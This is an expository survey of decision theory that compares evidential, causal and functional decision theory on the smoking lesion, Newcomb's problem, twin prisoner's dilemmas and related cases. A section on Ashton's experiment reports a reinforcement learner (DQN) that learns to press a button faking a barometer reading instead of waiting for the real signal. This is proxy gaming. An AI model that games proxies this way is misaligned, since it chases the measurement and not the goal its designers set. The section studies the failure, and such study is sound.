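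Nearly everyone sides with CDT here. The EDT agent treats being a non-smoker as a proxy for being healthy and abstains to improve the proxy, which the philosopher David Lewis called managing the news. CDT also does better by Sjölander's measure, the average utility when everyone follows the theory. If agents have correct models of the present population, they would all smoke under CDT, averaging −9.8, and all abstain under EDT, averaging −10.8. Sjölander proves that CDT never does worse than EDT by this measure if the agents' models are correct and following a theory affects utility only through the act. The second condition can fail in Newcomb's problem, where the forecast may depend on the theory the agent follows.

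But it is not obvious that a thoughtful EDT agent would abstain.

### The tickle defence

An agent with the lesion presumably feels some urge to smoke. If she notices the urge (the "tickle"), she has her bad news already, and smoking adds nothing to it. The philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed this reply in the early 1980s. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, reconstructs Eells's argument for Newcomb's problem, and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) applies it to smoking. It has four premises:

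1. The lesion can make a rational person smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look best.
2. The agent believes this about herself.
3. Before she acts, she knows what her beliefs and desires are.
4. Given that knowledge, her act carries no further information about the lesion.

P(cancer | smoke) and P(cancer | abstain) are therefore equal by the time the agent chooses, so EDT agrees with CDT. Suppose that everyone with the lesion has a craving and nobody else does. An agent who feels the craving already knows that she has the lesion, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. She expects 1 − 50 = −49 from smoking and −50 from abstaining, so she smokes.

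In his version, which doesn't need a common cause, Jeffrey argued that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and that by then she is so nearly certain what she will do that she can't learn much from the act itself.

Brian Skyrms objected that deliberation may never bring the agent to that point. He modelled deliberation as a gradual process in which her probability p of ending up smoking rises while smoking has the higher expected utility and falls while abstaining does. Like Eells and Jeffrey, he assumed that her choice becomes weaker evidence about cancer as she makes up her mind, so the difference between her risk of cancer given that she smokes and given that she abstains shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

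Skyrms's argument about Newcomb's problem also applies to the lesion case. Let p be the agent's probability that she will smoke, and let the gap be the difference between her probability of cancer given that she smokes and given that she abstains. Cancer is 100 times as bad as smoking is good, so she prefers to abstain whenever the gap exceeds 0.01. Suppose the gap is proportional to p(1 − p) and is 0.326 when p is 0.5. If she starts at p = 0.5, p falls and the gap shrinks until the options tie at p ≈ 0.008, where the gap is 0.01. If p fell any further, smoking would look better and p would rise again. She therefore stays almost sure that she will abstain but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent who starts out nearly certain that she will smoke ends up certain of it. CDT rules out abstaining altogether, so the theories still disagree.

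Huttegger's repair is to drop the assumption that evidence fades only as the agent becomes certain. He lets the two conditional probabilities change separately from p, moving towards each other as she learns about her own inclinations. They keep moving when the options tie, because an agent who still sees a correlation between her act and the lesion has more to learn. As the gap between the probabilities shrinks, the tie breaks in favour of smoking, and she ends up certain to smoke, perhaps after leaning towards not smoking for a while.

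This seems a better model of reflection than Skyrms's, since a tie in expected utility is a strange reason to stop thinking. It also doesn't require perfect self-knowledge. But in the example, reflection has to remove about 97% of the original gap, and it may not remove that much. Huttegger accepts that an agent may reasonably believe that hidden factors influence her choice and that reflection will never reveal them. He says that such an agent does not act "with integrity", meaning that her choice doesn't rest only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses.

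Lewis had already complained that a defence of this kind covers only fully rational agents, and that decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell what they want. Huttegger answers that any theory is demanding to use (users of CDT need an accurate causal picture, for example), so it is fair to compare the theories at their best. That is a good answer if the aim is to rank ideals, but Lewis's complaint still applies when choosing a rule for an agent with poor access to its own workings. The repair also makes EDT agree with CDT in Newcomb's problem, so it doesn't help anyone who prefers EDT for its usual answer there.

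### A lesion that changes how people reason

The first premise of the defence is that the lesion affects only beliefs and desires. *When to take one box, when to take two* describes a different kind of lesion. Everyone wants to smoke, and everyone knows that smoking and cancer are correlated but that neither causes the other. Interviews find no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and non-smokers. The remaining explanation is that the lesion inclines people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. The lesion produces no urge for the agent to notice, so her decision is her first evidence of whether she has it, and EDT recommends that she abstain.

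Eells thought this impossible, because a lesion can't affect which rule a rational person uses. The paper's reply is that careful thinkers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so many of them must be using the wrong rule. The philosopher Arif Ahmed objected that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, for whom EDT and CDT recommend the same choice. He is probably right about realistic lesions, but the story avoids the objection by stipulating that everyone has heard of the correlation.

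Suppose the agent can now pay for a test that reveals whether she has the lesion. Once she knows, she should smoke according to EDT, whatever the result. A CDT agent would smoke without the test, so she wouldn't pay for it. The paper argues that an EDT agent would pay, and that this is clearly irrational.

On the numbers above, whether she would pay to take the test or to avoid it depends on what she already believes about herself. If she is confident that she is the sort of person who abstains, she puts her cancer risk at 0.023. She then expects −2.3 from abstaining and −1.3, minus the price of the test, from taking it and then smoking, so she would pay up to 1 for it. If she has no idea which sort of person she is, she puts her risk at 0.108 and expects −9.8 from taking the test and then smoking, so she would pay to avoid it. Both attitudes seem odd, because the test result won't affect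 her choice.

Ahmed discusses a similar test in Newcomb's problem. He replies that the agent's act is evidence only before the test, so she faces different problems before and after it, and that assuming this difference can't matter begs the question against EDT. His position is consistent, but the first agent is then paying to escape a difficulty that exists only because of how she evaluates her options.

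### When everyone follows EDT

Another reply is that the smoking statistics can't apply to EDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion would be uncorrelated. For the agent's beliefs to be accurate, she would have to live among people who decide differently from her, without knowing that they do. Sjölander's equations give the same result. If everyone's actions follow from a decision theory and a model of the world, and the lesion influences neither, then the lesion has no effect on smoking.

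An FDT agent smokes, because whether she gets cancer doesn't depend on the output of her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares analyze a version in which only people with the lesion enjoy smoking, and the agent can't tell whether she enjoys it. She might therefore be running either of two procedures, one for each set of preferences. An agent who enjoys smoking supposes first that the smoke-lover's procedure returns "smoke" and then that it returns "abstain". Her chance of having the lesion is the same under both suppositions, and the output makes a difference only if she has it. Smoking therefore has the higher expected utility, by the probability of the lesion times the value of smoking, or 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 in the running example. In Newcomb's problem the forecast does depend on the procedure's output, so FDT can treat the two cases differently.

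Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. The Alignment Forum's entry *smoking lesion* keeps the problem but attributes the decision not to smoke only to "naive" EDT. It suggests telling the story with toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, to make it less confusing.

The reply about populations doesn't fully settle the question. If smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion, EDT agents have no reason to abstain, so those who enjoy smoking will smoke. If only people with the lesion enjoy it, the correlation returns.

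Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* builds a version of the problem around this loop. Half of a population of robots like smoking and gain 10 utility from it, and the other half lose 1. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys them all, whether or not they smoke, so each of them loses 100. The robots know all this but not which kind they are. Each robot uses its utility function to evaluate its options, but the part of it that forms beliefs has no access to that function or to the calculation, so the robot has no tickle from which to infer its kind.

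Suppose the robots follow EDT and occasionally act at random, so that each smokes at least 1% of the time. If they smoked only at random, smoking would not be evidence of being on the list, so the smoke-lovers would start smoking by choice. If all the smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would be near proof of being on the list, so they would stop. They settle at smoking 1.5% of the time. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being on the list, against about 50% for one that abstains, and the extra ten percentage points of risk exactly offset the pleasure of smoking. The smoke-lovers give up nearly all smoking, but the hunter still destroys them all. Under CDT they would all smoke and be better off by 10.

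Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help, because the robots never knew little enough for smoking to look better. This counts against MacDermott and colleagues' suggestion that updateless EDT could substitute for FDT. Demski concedes that the robots are badly designed, but thinks current AI systems could plausibly develop in this direction.

A reader's comment under the post describes a variant in which the same ignorance hurts CDT. A smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it and loses 90 if not, abstaining is worth 0, and the other robots never want to smoke. A CDT smoke-lover thinks it has an even chance of being on the list, expects smoking to yield 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so it must be on the list, and it smokes and gains 10. Another reader defends the CDT robot, arguing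 that an agent that can't tell which kind it is should be cautious.

FDT, calculated as Yudkowsky and Soares do it, gets the better result in both cases. The smoke-lover's output takes effect only in smoke-lovers, all of whom are on the list, so smoking is ahead by 0.5 × 10 = 5 in either version. Demski's case is therefore a real problem for EDT, but the two cases together don't favour CDT. They mainly show how badly a robot can do when its beliefs don't account for its own goals.

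Yudkowsky and Soares offer a replacement for the lesion that involves no hidden desires. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If an EDT agent is almost sure that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, and she expects to end up $900 down. She takes the $1, which confirms her belief. CDT and FDT agents take the $100. The case does depend on where the agent starts, since an EDT agent who expects to take the $100 will take it. (Agents that reason by proof can fall into a similar trap.)

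### The dog and the barometer

Learning algorithms can make the same mistake without following an explicit decision theory. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) tested two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards, on a toy problem about a dog in Scotland.

The dog wants a walk and has to choose whether to wear its coat. Without the coat, it scores 8 in sunshine and −8 in rain. With the coat, it scores −8 in sunshine and 4 in rain. Air pressure is high or low with equal chance in each period, and the weather in the next period matches it 90% of the time. The dog can't see the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time. It can also wait, or spend the same time pressing a button that sets the barometer to high. Either option lowers its score by 1.

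A genuine high reading means an 82% chance of sun, so going out without a coat is worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12. After the button press, the chance of sun is 50%, so the same walk is worth 0 on average. The best strategy is to wait for a genuine high reading, which earns about 4.1 on average. A dog that presses the button whenever the reading is low earns about 2.1.

Ashton trained each algorithm ten times with its default settings. A2C, an on-policy method, improves the policy it is currently following. It learned to wait in all ten runs, averaging 4.15. DQN, an off-policy method, estimates the value of the best policy from experience gathered under other policies. It learned to press the button in all ten runs, averaging 2.05. When Ashton let the dog see the pressure directly, neither algorithm pressed the button. He also tested a version in which the pressure persisted from one period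 to the next, which made the current weather informative too. A2C again found the best strategy, averaging 3.58, while DQN again pressed the button, averaging 0.87.

He hypothesizes that DQN did worse because it learns from a memory of past steps, and the stored state doesn't record whether the dog had just pressed the button. Rewards that followed genuine high readings are therefore mixed with rewards that followed faked ones. He suspects that A2C did better because its current policy carries some information about what it has just done. He also allows that adding past actions to the state might solve the problem, and that A2C's success might be specific to this environment. The experiment shows that an algorithm can take 100,000 actions and still fail to distinguish a reading from what it measures, but two algorithms on one toy problem can't show that on-policy methods are safe in general.

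Later work studies a harder version, in which the learner has only records of other people's decisions. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) explains that such records can mislead if the people making the decisions knew something they didn't write down. For example, if doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked very ill, the records could make the drug look harmful. Some researchers add a few new trials to the records. But most research on reinforcement learning still ignores hidden common causes, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026).

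### Whether the cure is better counterfactuals

*Embedded Agency* claims that an agent can avoid causal Goodhart only by getting its counterfactuals right, meaning its beliefs about what would happen if it took various actions. If so, part of the problem of bad proxies belongs to decision theory. The survey adds that decision theory also depends on the problem of bad proxies, because an agent that plans ahead needs counterfactuals about its own future decisions, and so has to work out how far to trust its future self.

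The claim is hard to deny in a weak sense, because an agent that expects the right consequences from pressing the button won't press it. But the agent may not need a causal theory to form that expectation. An EDT agent with good records could look up how often the sun came out after somebody pressed the button, find that it was half the time, and leave the button alone. It would go wrong only if it conditioned on "the barometer reads high" instead of on its act, "I pressed the button". The same goes for the teacher who changes the grades. CDT isn't enough to prevent the mistake either, since a CDT dog will press the button if its causal graph wrongly includes an arrow from the barometer to the weather.

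EDT and CDT therefore recommend the same act in most everyday cases of causal Goodhart. They disagree when the common cause also influences the agent's choice and the agent can't observe that influence, as with a lesion that changes how people reason. In those cases, the survey's claim holds in a stronger sense, because even an accurate record of what accompanied each act would lead an EDT agent to abstain.

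The survey also warns that the right theory of counterfactuals wouldn't be sufficient. A Bayesian learner has little guarantee of choosing well unless one of its hypotheses is exactly true, and an agent much smaller than its world can't count on having such a hypothesis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends a practical safeguard, which is to test a proxy under the interventions it will guide. A few deliberate, recorded button presses would have revealed the problem with the barometer. But a similar trial would not persuade the EDT agent to smoke. If researchers decided by coin toss who smoked, they would find cancer in 10.8% of both groups. An EDT agent who couldn't detect the lesion's influence on her would accept this result and still abstain, because her own choice isn't randomized.

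## Predictions made before the choice

In the smoking problem, the lesion does not depend on how the agent decides. Newcomb's problem replaces the lesion with a prediction of her decision. The agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only Box B. A reliable predictor has already examined her. It put the million in Box B if it expected her to take only that box, and left Box B empty if it expected her to take both. She knows all of this except what the predictor expected.

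| | Box B is empty | Box B is full |
|---|---|---|
| Take Box B only | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, explains that Nozick presented this as a clash between two principles. One is to maximise expected utility, using probabilities conditional on the act. The other is dominance, which is to choose an act if its outcome is at least as good as the alternative's in every possible state and better in some, provided the choice doesn't affect which state holds. Dominance favours taking both boxes, because doing so pays $1,000 more in each column of the table and the contents of Box B are already settled.

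Let R be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. An EDT agent conditions on each act:

E(U | one box) = 1,000,000 · R

E(U | both boxes) = 1,000 + 1,000,000 · (1 − R)

Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy, R, is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. With Price's figure of 99%, the expected value is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. At 51%, the values are $510,000 and $491,000. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 60%, but *When to take one box, when to take two* plausibly suggests that many people would still take one.

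The calculation requires the agent to apply R to herself, given everything she knows, including how her deliberation is going. The tickle defence denies that she should do this. The calculation also requires her to give one-boxing a nonzero probability, because she cannot condition on one-boxing if she is certain that she will take both boxes.

A CDT agent holds the contents of Box B fixed. Let p be her probability that it is full:

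E(U | do(one box)) = 1,000,000 · p

E(U | do(both boxes)) = 1,000,000 · p + 1,000

The CDT agent takes both boxes no matter what p is or how accurate the predictor is. Once she expects to take both, she correctly believes that Box B is probably empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, she expects $11,000, the same amount the EDT agent would expect from taking both.

An FDT agent notices that her own deliberation and the predictor's model of her compute the same function. When she supposes that this function returns "one box", the forecast changes to match, so Box B is full with probability 0.99 and she expects $990,000. When she supposes that it returns "both boxes", she expects only $11,000, so she takes one box. Her figures are the same as the EDT agent's, but she would still smoke in the lesion problem, because a lesion doesn't model her decision. A UDT agent also takes one box, because that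 is the better policy as judged before the predictor examines her.

### Playing against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version in which a player faces a psychological twin who reasons exactly as she does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

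These are the payoffs in the table above, with the twin's cooperation in place of a full Box B. Lewis pointed out the equivalence in 1979. A CDT agent reasons that nothing she does will affect her twin and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and they get $1,000 each. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation would be excellent evidence of her twin's. An FDT agent asks what would happen if the reasoning that she and her twin share ended in "cooperate", finds that she would get $1,000,000, and cooperates.

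An ordinary causal graph isn't enough to describe the match between the twins, even if it includes a common cause. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) gives an example. Maya engineers and Chinese mapmakers, who have never been in contact, each build a calculating machine and use it to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. An observer inspects both machines and confirms that they work, but doesn't work out the product. In a causal graph, once the observer knows the state of each machine, nothing else connects their outputs. The graph therefore implies that if a digit on one machine is odd, the corresponding digit on the other is as likely to be even as odd, when in fact the digits will match.

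Timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT that Yudkowsky published in 2010, repairs the graph by adding a node for the answer to the sum, with an arrow to each machine's output. In the twin dilemma, the extra node stands for the output of the agent's own algorithm, and the agent intervenes there. The observer's beliefs about the calculators require the extra node, but that doesn't show that an agent should intervene on it. A CDT agent could add the node to her graph, still intervene on her physical act, and defect.

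She might also object that nobody can control an abstract function, let alone a forecast made last week. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a deterministic agent can physically do only one thing, so a CDT agent also compares situations that cannot all occur. That seems a good answer to the charge that FDT agents are deluded, but it doesn't favor either theory.

Human players resemble one another but aren't exact copies, as programs can be. How much resemblance an agent needs in order to cooperate depends on her decision theory. With these payoffs, an EDT agent cooperates if doing so raises her probability that the other player will cooperate by more than 0.0005 and defecting lowers it by more than 0.0005. Suppose she has seen equal numbers of similar people cooperate and defect, and treats her own choice as one more observation. According to *When to take one box, when to take two*, she should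 cooperate if she has seen fewer than about 1,000 cases. An FDT agent would want to know whether the other player reaches decisions by the same procedure, which she can't learn from such a tally.

The paper favours defecting against a stranger. If people from one population meet at random, cooperators face the same mix of partners as defectors and earn $1,000 less. Cooperators earn more on average only if there are several populations and people meet others from their own. Suppose 90% of one population cooperates and 10% of a second, equally large population does. The average cooperator then earns $820,000 and the average defector $181,000, although defectors earn $1,000 more than cooperators within each population.

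The paper adds a case in which EDT reasoning looks less attractive. A conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people are conservatives. She takes her decision to vote as evidence that other conscientious people will vote too. Under EDT she should stay at home, because voting would be bad news about the result.

### The argument from winnings

Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Then 990 one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and 10 leave with nothing, while 990 two-boxers leave with $1,000 and 10 leave with $1,001,000. One-boxers cite this difference in their "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against two-boxing.

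Causal theorists answer that the two groups had different options. Nearly every one-boxer had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and nearly every two-boxer had a choice between nothing and $1,000. Each two-boxer took the larger of the sums available to her. Lewis, whom Price quotes, described the one-boxers as "richly pre-rewarded". Joyce argued in 1999 that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a two-boxer's small winnings therefore don't show that she reasoned badly.

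The commuter's attendance records had the same pattern. The car was better than the train on both icy and clear mornings, but drivers did worse overall because they drove mostly on icy ones. Two-boxers likewise get $1,000 more than one-boxers whether Box B is full or empty, but do worse overall because their Box B is usually empty. The commuter has no reason to take the train for the sake of better weather, since her choice doesn't affect the weather. If Box B is like the weather in this respect, the agent should take both boxes.

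Nozick illustrated the point by imagining a friend on the far side of the boxes who can see into Box B. Whatever the friend sees, they will hope the chooser takes both boxes, and it is hard to explain why she should ignore advice she can foresee. But a one-boxer can reply that the friends of people who would follow such advice usually see an empty Box B. The weather, unlike Box B, doesn't depend on a forecast of how the commuter will travel.

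Lewis thought that the debate was "hopelessly deadlocked", since each side could consistently go on interpreting the winnings in its own way. Price tries to break the deadlock by changing the idea of causation that both sides share. He borrows this approach from a debate about chance. Normally, someone who knows that a coin is fair should be 50% confident of heads. If she also has a trustworthy crystal ball that shows heads, she should expect heads. The philosopher Ned Hall suggested that the coin's chance of landing heads is then not really 50%. Price similarly proposes that if a rational agent has considered everything and still finds her act informative about Box B, she should count the box's contents as causally dependent on her act.

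On this view, EDT and CDT agents both take one box when the predictor seems supernatural, and both take two in more realistic cases. Price expects people on each side to suspect a verbal trick. A drawback of the proposal is that causal theorists would have to accept that a choice can affect an earlier prediction, which most of them deny.

### What makes a test fair

The argument from winnings has force only if the winnings depend on something that a decision theory should be responsible for. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. A mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem is unfair to FDT agents, because the money depends on their behaviour in a different problem. A predictor that scanned people's brains and left Box B empty for followers of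 CDT would also be unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's predictor treats all one-boxers alike, whether they follow EDT, FDT or a superstition.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no theory could win every problem. They claim only that they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because they don't have a precise definition of fairness. Suppose that someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. Although the outcome depends only on behaviour, the FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent may win. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who faces a copy of a CDT agent. They know of no general method for translating a problem from one agent to another in this way.

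A causal theorist can also question the word "behaviour". The predictor fills the boxes before the agent acts, so it responds to what she *would* do, and in practice to some trait it uses to infer this. A CDT agent in front of the boxes can still choose her act, but she can't choose what traits she had last week. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she only needs to take one box predictably to be paid. Both sides describe the same causal story correctly, but they disagree about whether an agent should treat being predictable in a certain way as part of her choice.

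Arbital describes a possible counterexample in the other direction, a tournament of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in which 99 players follow logical decision theories (the family that includes FDT and UDT) and one follows CDT. Suppose the payoffs are those of the twin dilemma, everyone plays everyone else once, and players can't recognise one another. The 99 cooperate, because nearly all of their opponents reason as they do, and they average about $989,900 a match. The CDT player defects and gets $1,001,000 in every match.

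If an FDT player took the CDT player's seat and the other 99 choices stayed fixed, it would cooperate and get $1,000,000, which is $1,000 less than the CDT player got. An FDT agent denies that the other choices would stay fixed, because if its procedure returned "defect", the other players would defect too and everyone would get $1,000. The tournament doesn't settle the dispute, since the verdict depends on which comparison one considers legitimate.

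### Binding oneself in advance

Before the predictor examines her, a CDT agent is willing to become a one-boxer. Suppose someone offers her a contract, effective before the examination, that forces her to take only Box B. Signing it would cause the predictor to expect her to take one box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the contract raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it.

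She would refuse a similar contract that forced her not to smoke, because it wouldn't affect the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares use this contrast to rebut the usual argument that anyone who smokes must also take both boxes. By the CDT agent's own causal standards, Newcomb's problem differs from the lesion problem. They conclude that a better theory would let her take one box when the time comes, without a contract.

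A program that can edit its own code could commit itself without a contract. But an edit made on Monday can't affect a forecast made on Sunday. A CDT program would therefore rewrite itself to take one box if the predictor examined it after the edit, and both boxes if the predictor examined it before, even if the two forecasts were equally reliable. It would also cooperate with copies made from the new code and defect against copies that already existed. The rewritten program's behaviour would depend on the date of the edit, even though that date doesn't affect how predictable the program is.

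A causal theorist can reply that becoming irrational is sometimes beneficial, but that this doesn't make irrational acts rational. An FDT agent that expected to meet the mind reader who pays two-boxers would also have a reason to rewrite itself as a two-boxer. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT agents don't want to change their theory in fair problems, so this argument also depends on what counts as fair.

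### Forecasts from ordinary statistics

Whether the contents of Box B are like the weather may depend on how the predictor works. Ahmed, who favours one-boxing, has called the problem science fiction. *When to take one box, when to take two* argues that a predictor could exceed 50.05% accuracy using only surveys, because some kinds of people are presumably more likely than others to take one box.

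In one of its examples, 80% of the population belongs to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belongs to a group in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9% of the large group. It correctly predicts the choices of 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. To learn the rates, the predictor would have to watch people make what they believed was the real choice, so it would have to deceive early participants about its record. It would then adjust its advertised accuracy to match the accuracy it could achieve.

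Participants must not know both their group and how the predictor treats it, or the test can't distinguish EDT from CDT. A participant in the large group who knew both would assign probability 0.139 to Box B being full whatever she did, so EDT and CDT agents would both take both boxes. If she doesn't know her group, her choice is evidence about it. Taking one box raises her probability of being in the small group from 0.2 to 0.73, and her probability that Box B is full to 0.77. If she takes both boxes, her probability that Box B is full is 0.23. An EDT agent therefore values taking one box at $770,000 and taking both at $231,000.

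The paper recommends taking both boxes here, for the reason that nearly everyone would smoke in the lesion problem. Her group is a common cause of her choice and the forecast, and she can't change it by choosing differently. To persuade people who find the personal forecast distracting, the paper adds an impersonal version. The predictor surveys the population and fills every Box B if most people take one box, or none if most take two. Participants know that the majority makes up 80% of the population, but not which side it is on. A participant who starts with even odds and considers herself typical calculates that

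P(Box B is full | one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

An EDT agent takes one box again. But in this version, one-boxers can't argue that they end up richer than two-boxers, because every Box B has the same contents and two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more.

In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their preference from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which uncertain people act as though they could influence something already settled. The program didn't exist and the stakes were around a dollar, so participants had little reason to think hard. The result is also consistent with a considered preference for good news.

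The statistical version weakens the claim that Newcomb's problem is fair. Two members of the same group who would choose differently get the same forecast, or the same chance of one, so the predictor responds to their group rather than to what they would do. By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, this is an unfair test. It is also unclear whether an FDT agent would take one box, since she would do so only if the predictor's data came from people whose decisions depended on the same procedure as hers. If the groups differed in diet or ancestry, she would treat the forecast like the lesion and take both boxes.

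The paper argues that a predictor with near-perfect accuracy would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail, so she might be the simulation. If she gives this a probability of one half and cares about the real participant, causal reasoning favors one-boxing, with an expected gain of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. The paper concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version. This depends on the participant being unable to tell whether she is the simulation. The paper accepts that if a simulation had no conscious experience, she would know she wasn't one, and the case would be like the statistical one. She would then take both boxes and, because the predictor was almost never wrong, almost always get $1,000.

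### Teaching everyone the same theory

Sjölander tries to replace the argument about deserved winnings with a measurement, the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got everyone to follow the same theory. He writes this average as E(U(d)), where d is the theory.

CDT's advantage over EDT in the lesion problem depended on the assumptions that agents have correct models and that their decision theory affects utility only through the act. Sjölander introduces personal decision theory, which does at least as well as any other theory under the same assumptions.

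In his formulation, a CDT agent maximises an act's average effect on the population, while an agent who follows personal decision theory maximises its expected effect on herself. Suppose that smoking makes 60% of people better off (utility 1 instead of 0) and the other 40% worse off (0 instead of 1). If everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke, and average utility would be 0.6. If everyone followed personal decision theory, each person would smoke only if it made her better off, and average utility would be 1.

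The first assumption is very strong when applied to the new theory. In Sjölander's equations, an agent's characteristics and act fully determine her utility, so an agent with a correct personal model knows exactly what each act will bring. The theorem then shows little more than that people who know the consequences of their options will choose well. Sjölander also suspects that some causal theorists already had personal expectations in mind, in which case the new theory is largely a clarification of CDT.

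The second assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem, where the measure becomes

E(U(d)) = 1,000 · P(takes both) + 1,000,000 · (1 − P(forecast is "both"))

where both probabilities are those that would hold if everyone followed d. Followers of CDT and of personal decision theory take both boxes. Followers of EDT take one, if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a "both" forecast is higher when everyone follows CDT than when everyone follows EDT. Assuming that theories which lead to the same act get the same forecasts, CDT does better if Δ is below 0.001, and EDT does better if Δ is above it.

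For a predictor that examines each person's reasoning and is right 99% of the time, Δ is 0.98. People would average $990,000 under EDT and $11,000 under CDT. For a predictor that relies on birthplace, teaching people a new theory would not change the forecasts, so Δ is zero and CDT does better by $1,000. Sjölander adds that if a slight tendency to take both boxes hardly affected the forecast, a theory that told people to take both boxes occasionally, at random, could beat both EDT and CDT.

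An EDT agent also uses a threshold of 0.001. She takes one box if the probability of a "both" forecast is at least 0.001 higher among people who take both boxes than among people who take one. A predictor's track record reveals this correlation in the existing population, but not Δ, which is the effect of changing what people believe about decision-making. To find Δ, the policy-maker would need to know what the predictor looks at, or teach some people a different theory and see whether the forecasts about them changed.

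In the impersonal version, this measure can diverge widely from advice to an individual. Suppose the policy-maker teaches everyone before the predictor carries out its survey. If everyone learns to take one box, the survey finds a population of one-boxers and everyone gets $1,000,000. If everyone learns CDT, everyone gets $1,000. One-boxing therefore does better on Sjölander's measure, even in the case that *When to take one box, when to take two* constructed to make two-boxing look obvious. A causal theorist can accept both results. She would want schools to teach one-boxing, because the teaching causes the predictor to fill the boxes, but once the survey was over she would take both boxes herself.

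## Choices that depend on what the agent has observed

An EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because her choice is evidence about what Box B contains. If she could see into the box, her choice would no longer be evidence about its contents. In Gary Drescher's version of the problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in Box B if it expected the agent to take only that box when she saw the money in it, and otherwise left it empty. Suppose the agent looks and sees the million.

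An EDT agent now conditions on the full box as well as on her act. She expects $1,001,000 from taking both boxes and $1,000,000 from taking one, so she takes both. A CDT agent calculates the same figures and also takes both. In MacDermott and colleagues' graphs, the EDT agent's act was evidence about her decision rule and therefore about the prediction. Once she has seen the prediction, her act no longer changes her expected winnings through that path.

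The predictor can foresee this reasoning. If its predictions are right 99% of the time, an agent who would take both boxes usually finds Box B empty and averages 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent who takes one box when Box B is full and both when it is empty averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

Making the box transparent therefore costs the EDT agent $979,000 on average. She can work this out in advance, so she would pay up to that much for a blindfold, as long as the predictor knew she would be wearing it. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, because an agent who can ignore information shouldn't expect it to harm her.

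An FDT agent takes only Box B, even when she can see the million dollars inside it. She reasons that if her decision procedure returned "both boxes" at the sight of a full box, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left Box B empty. She values "both boxes" at $11,000 and "one box" at $990,010. A UDT agent makes the same choice by comparing policies before she looks. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people who consider the problem think the agent should take both boxes.

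### The driver in the desert

To make leaving the $1,000 seem less strange, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Being left in the desert is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

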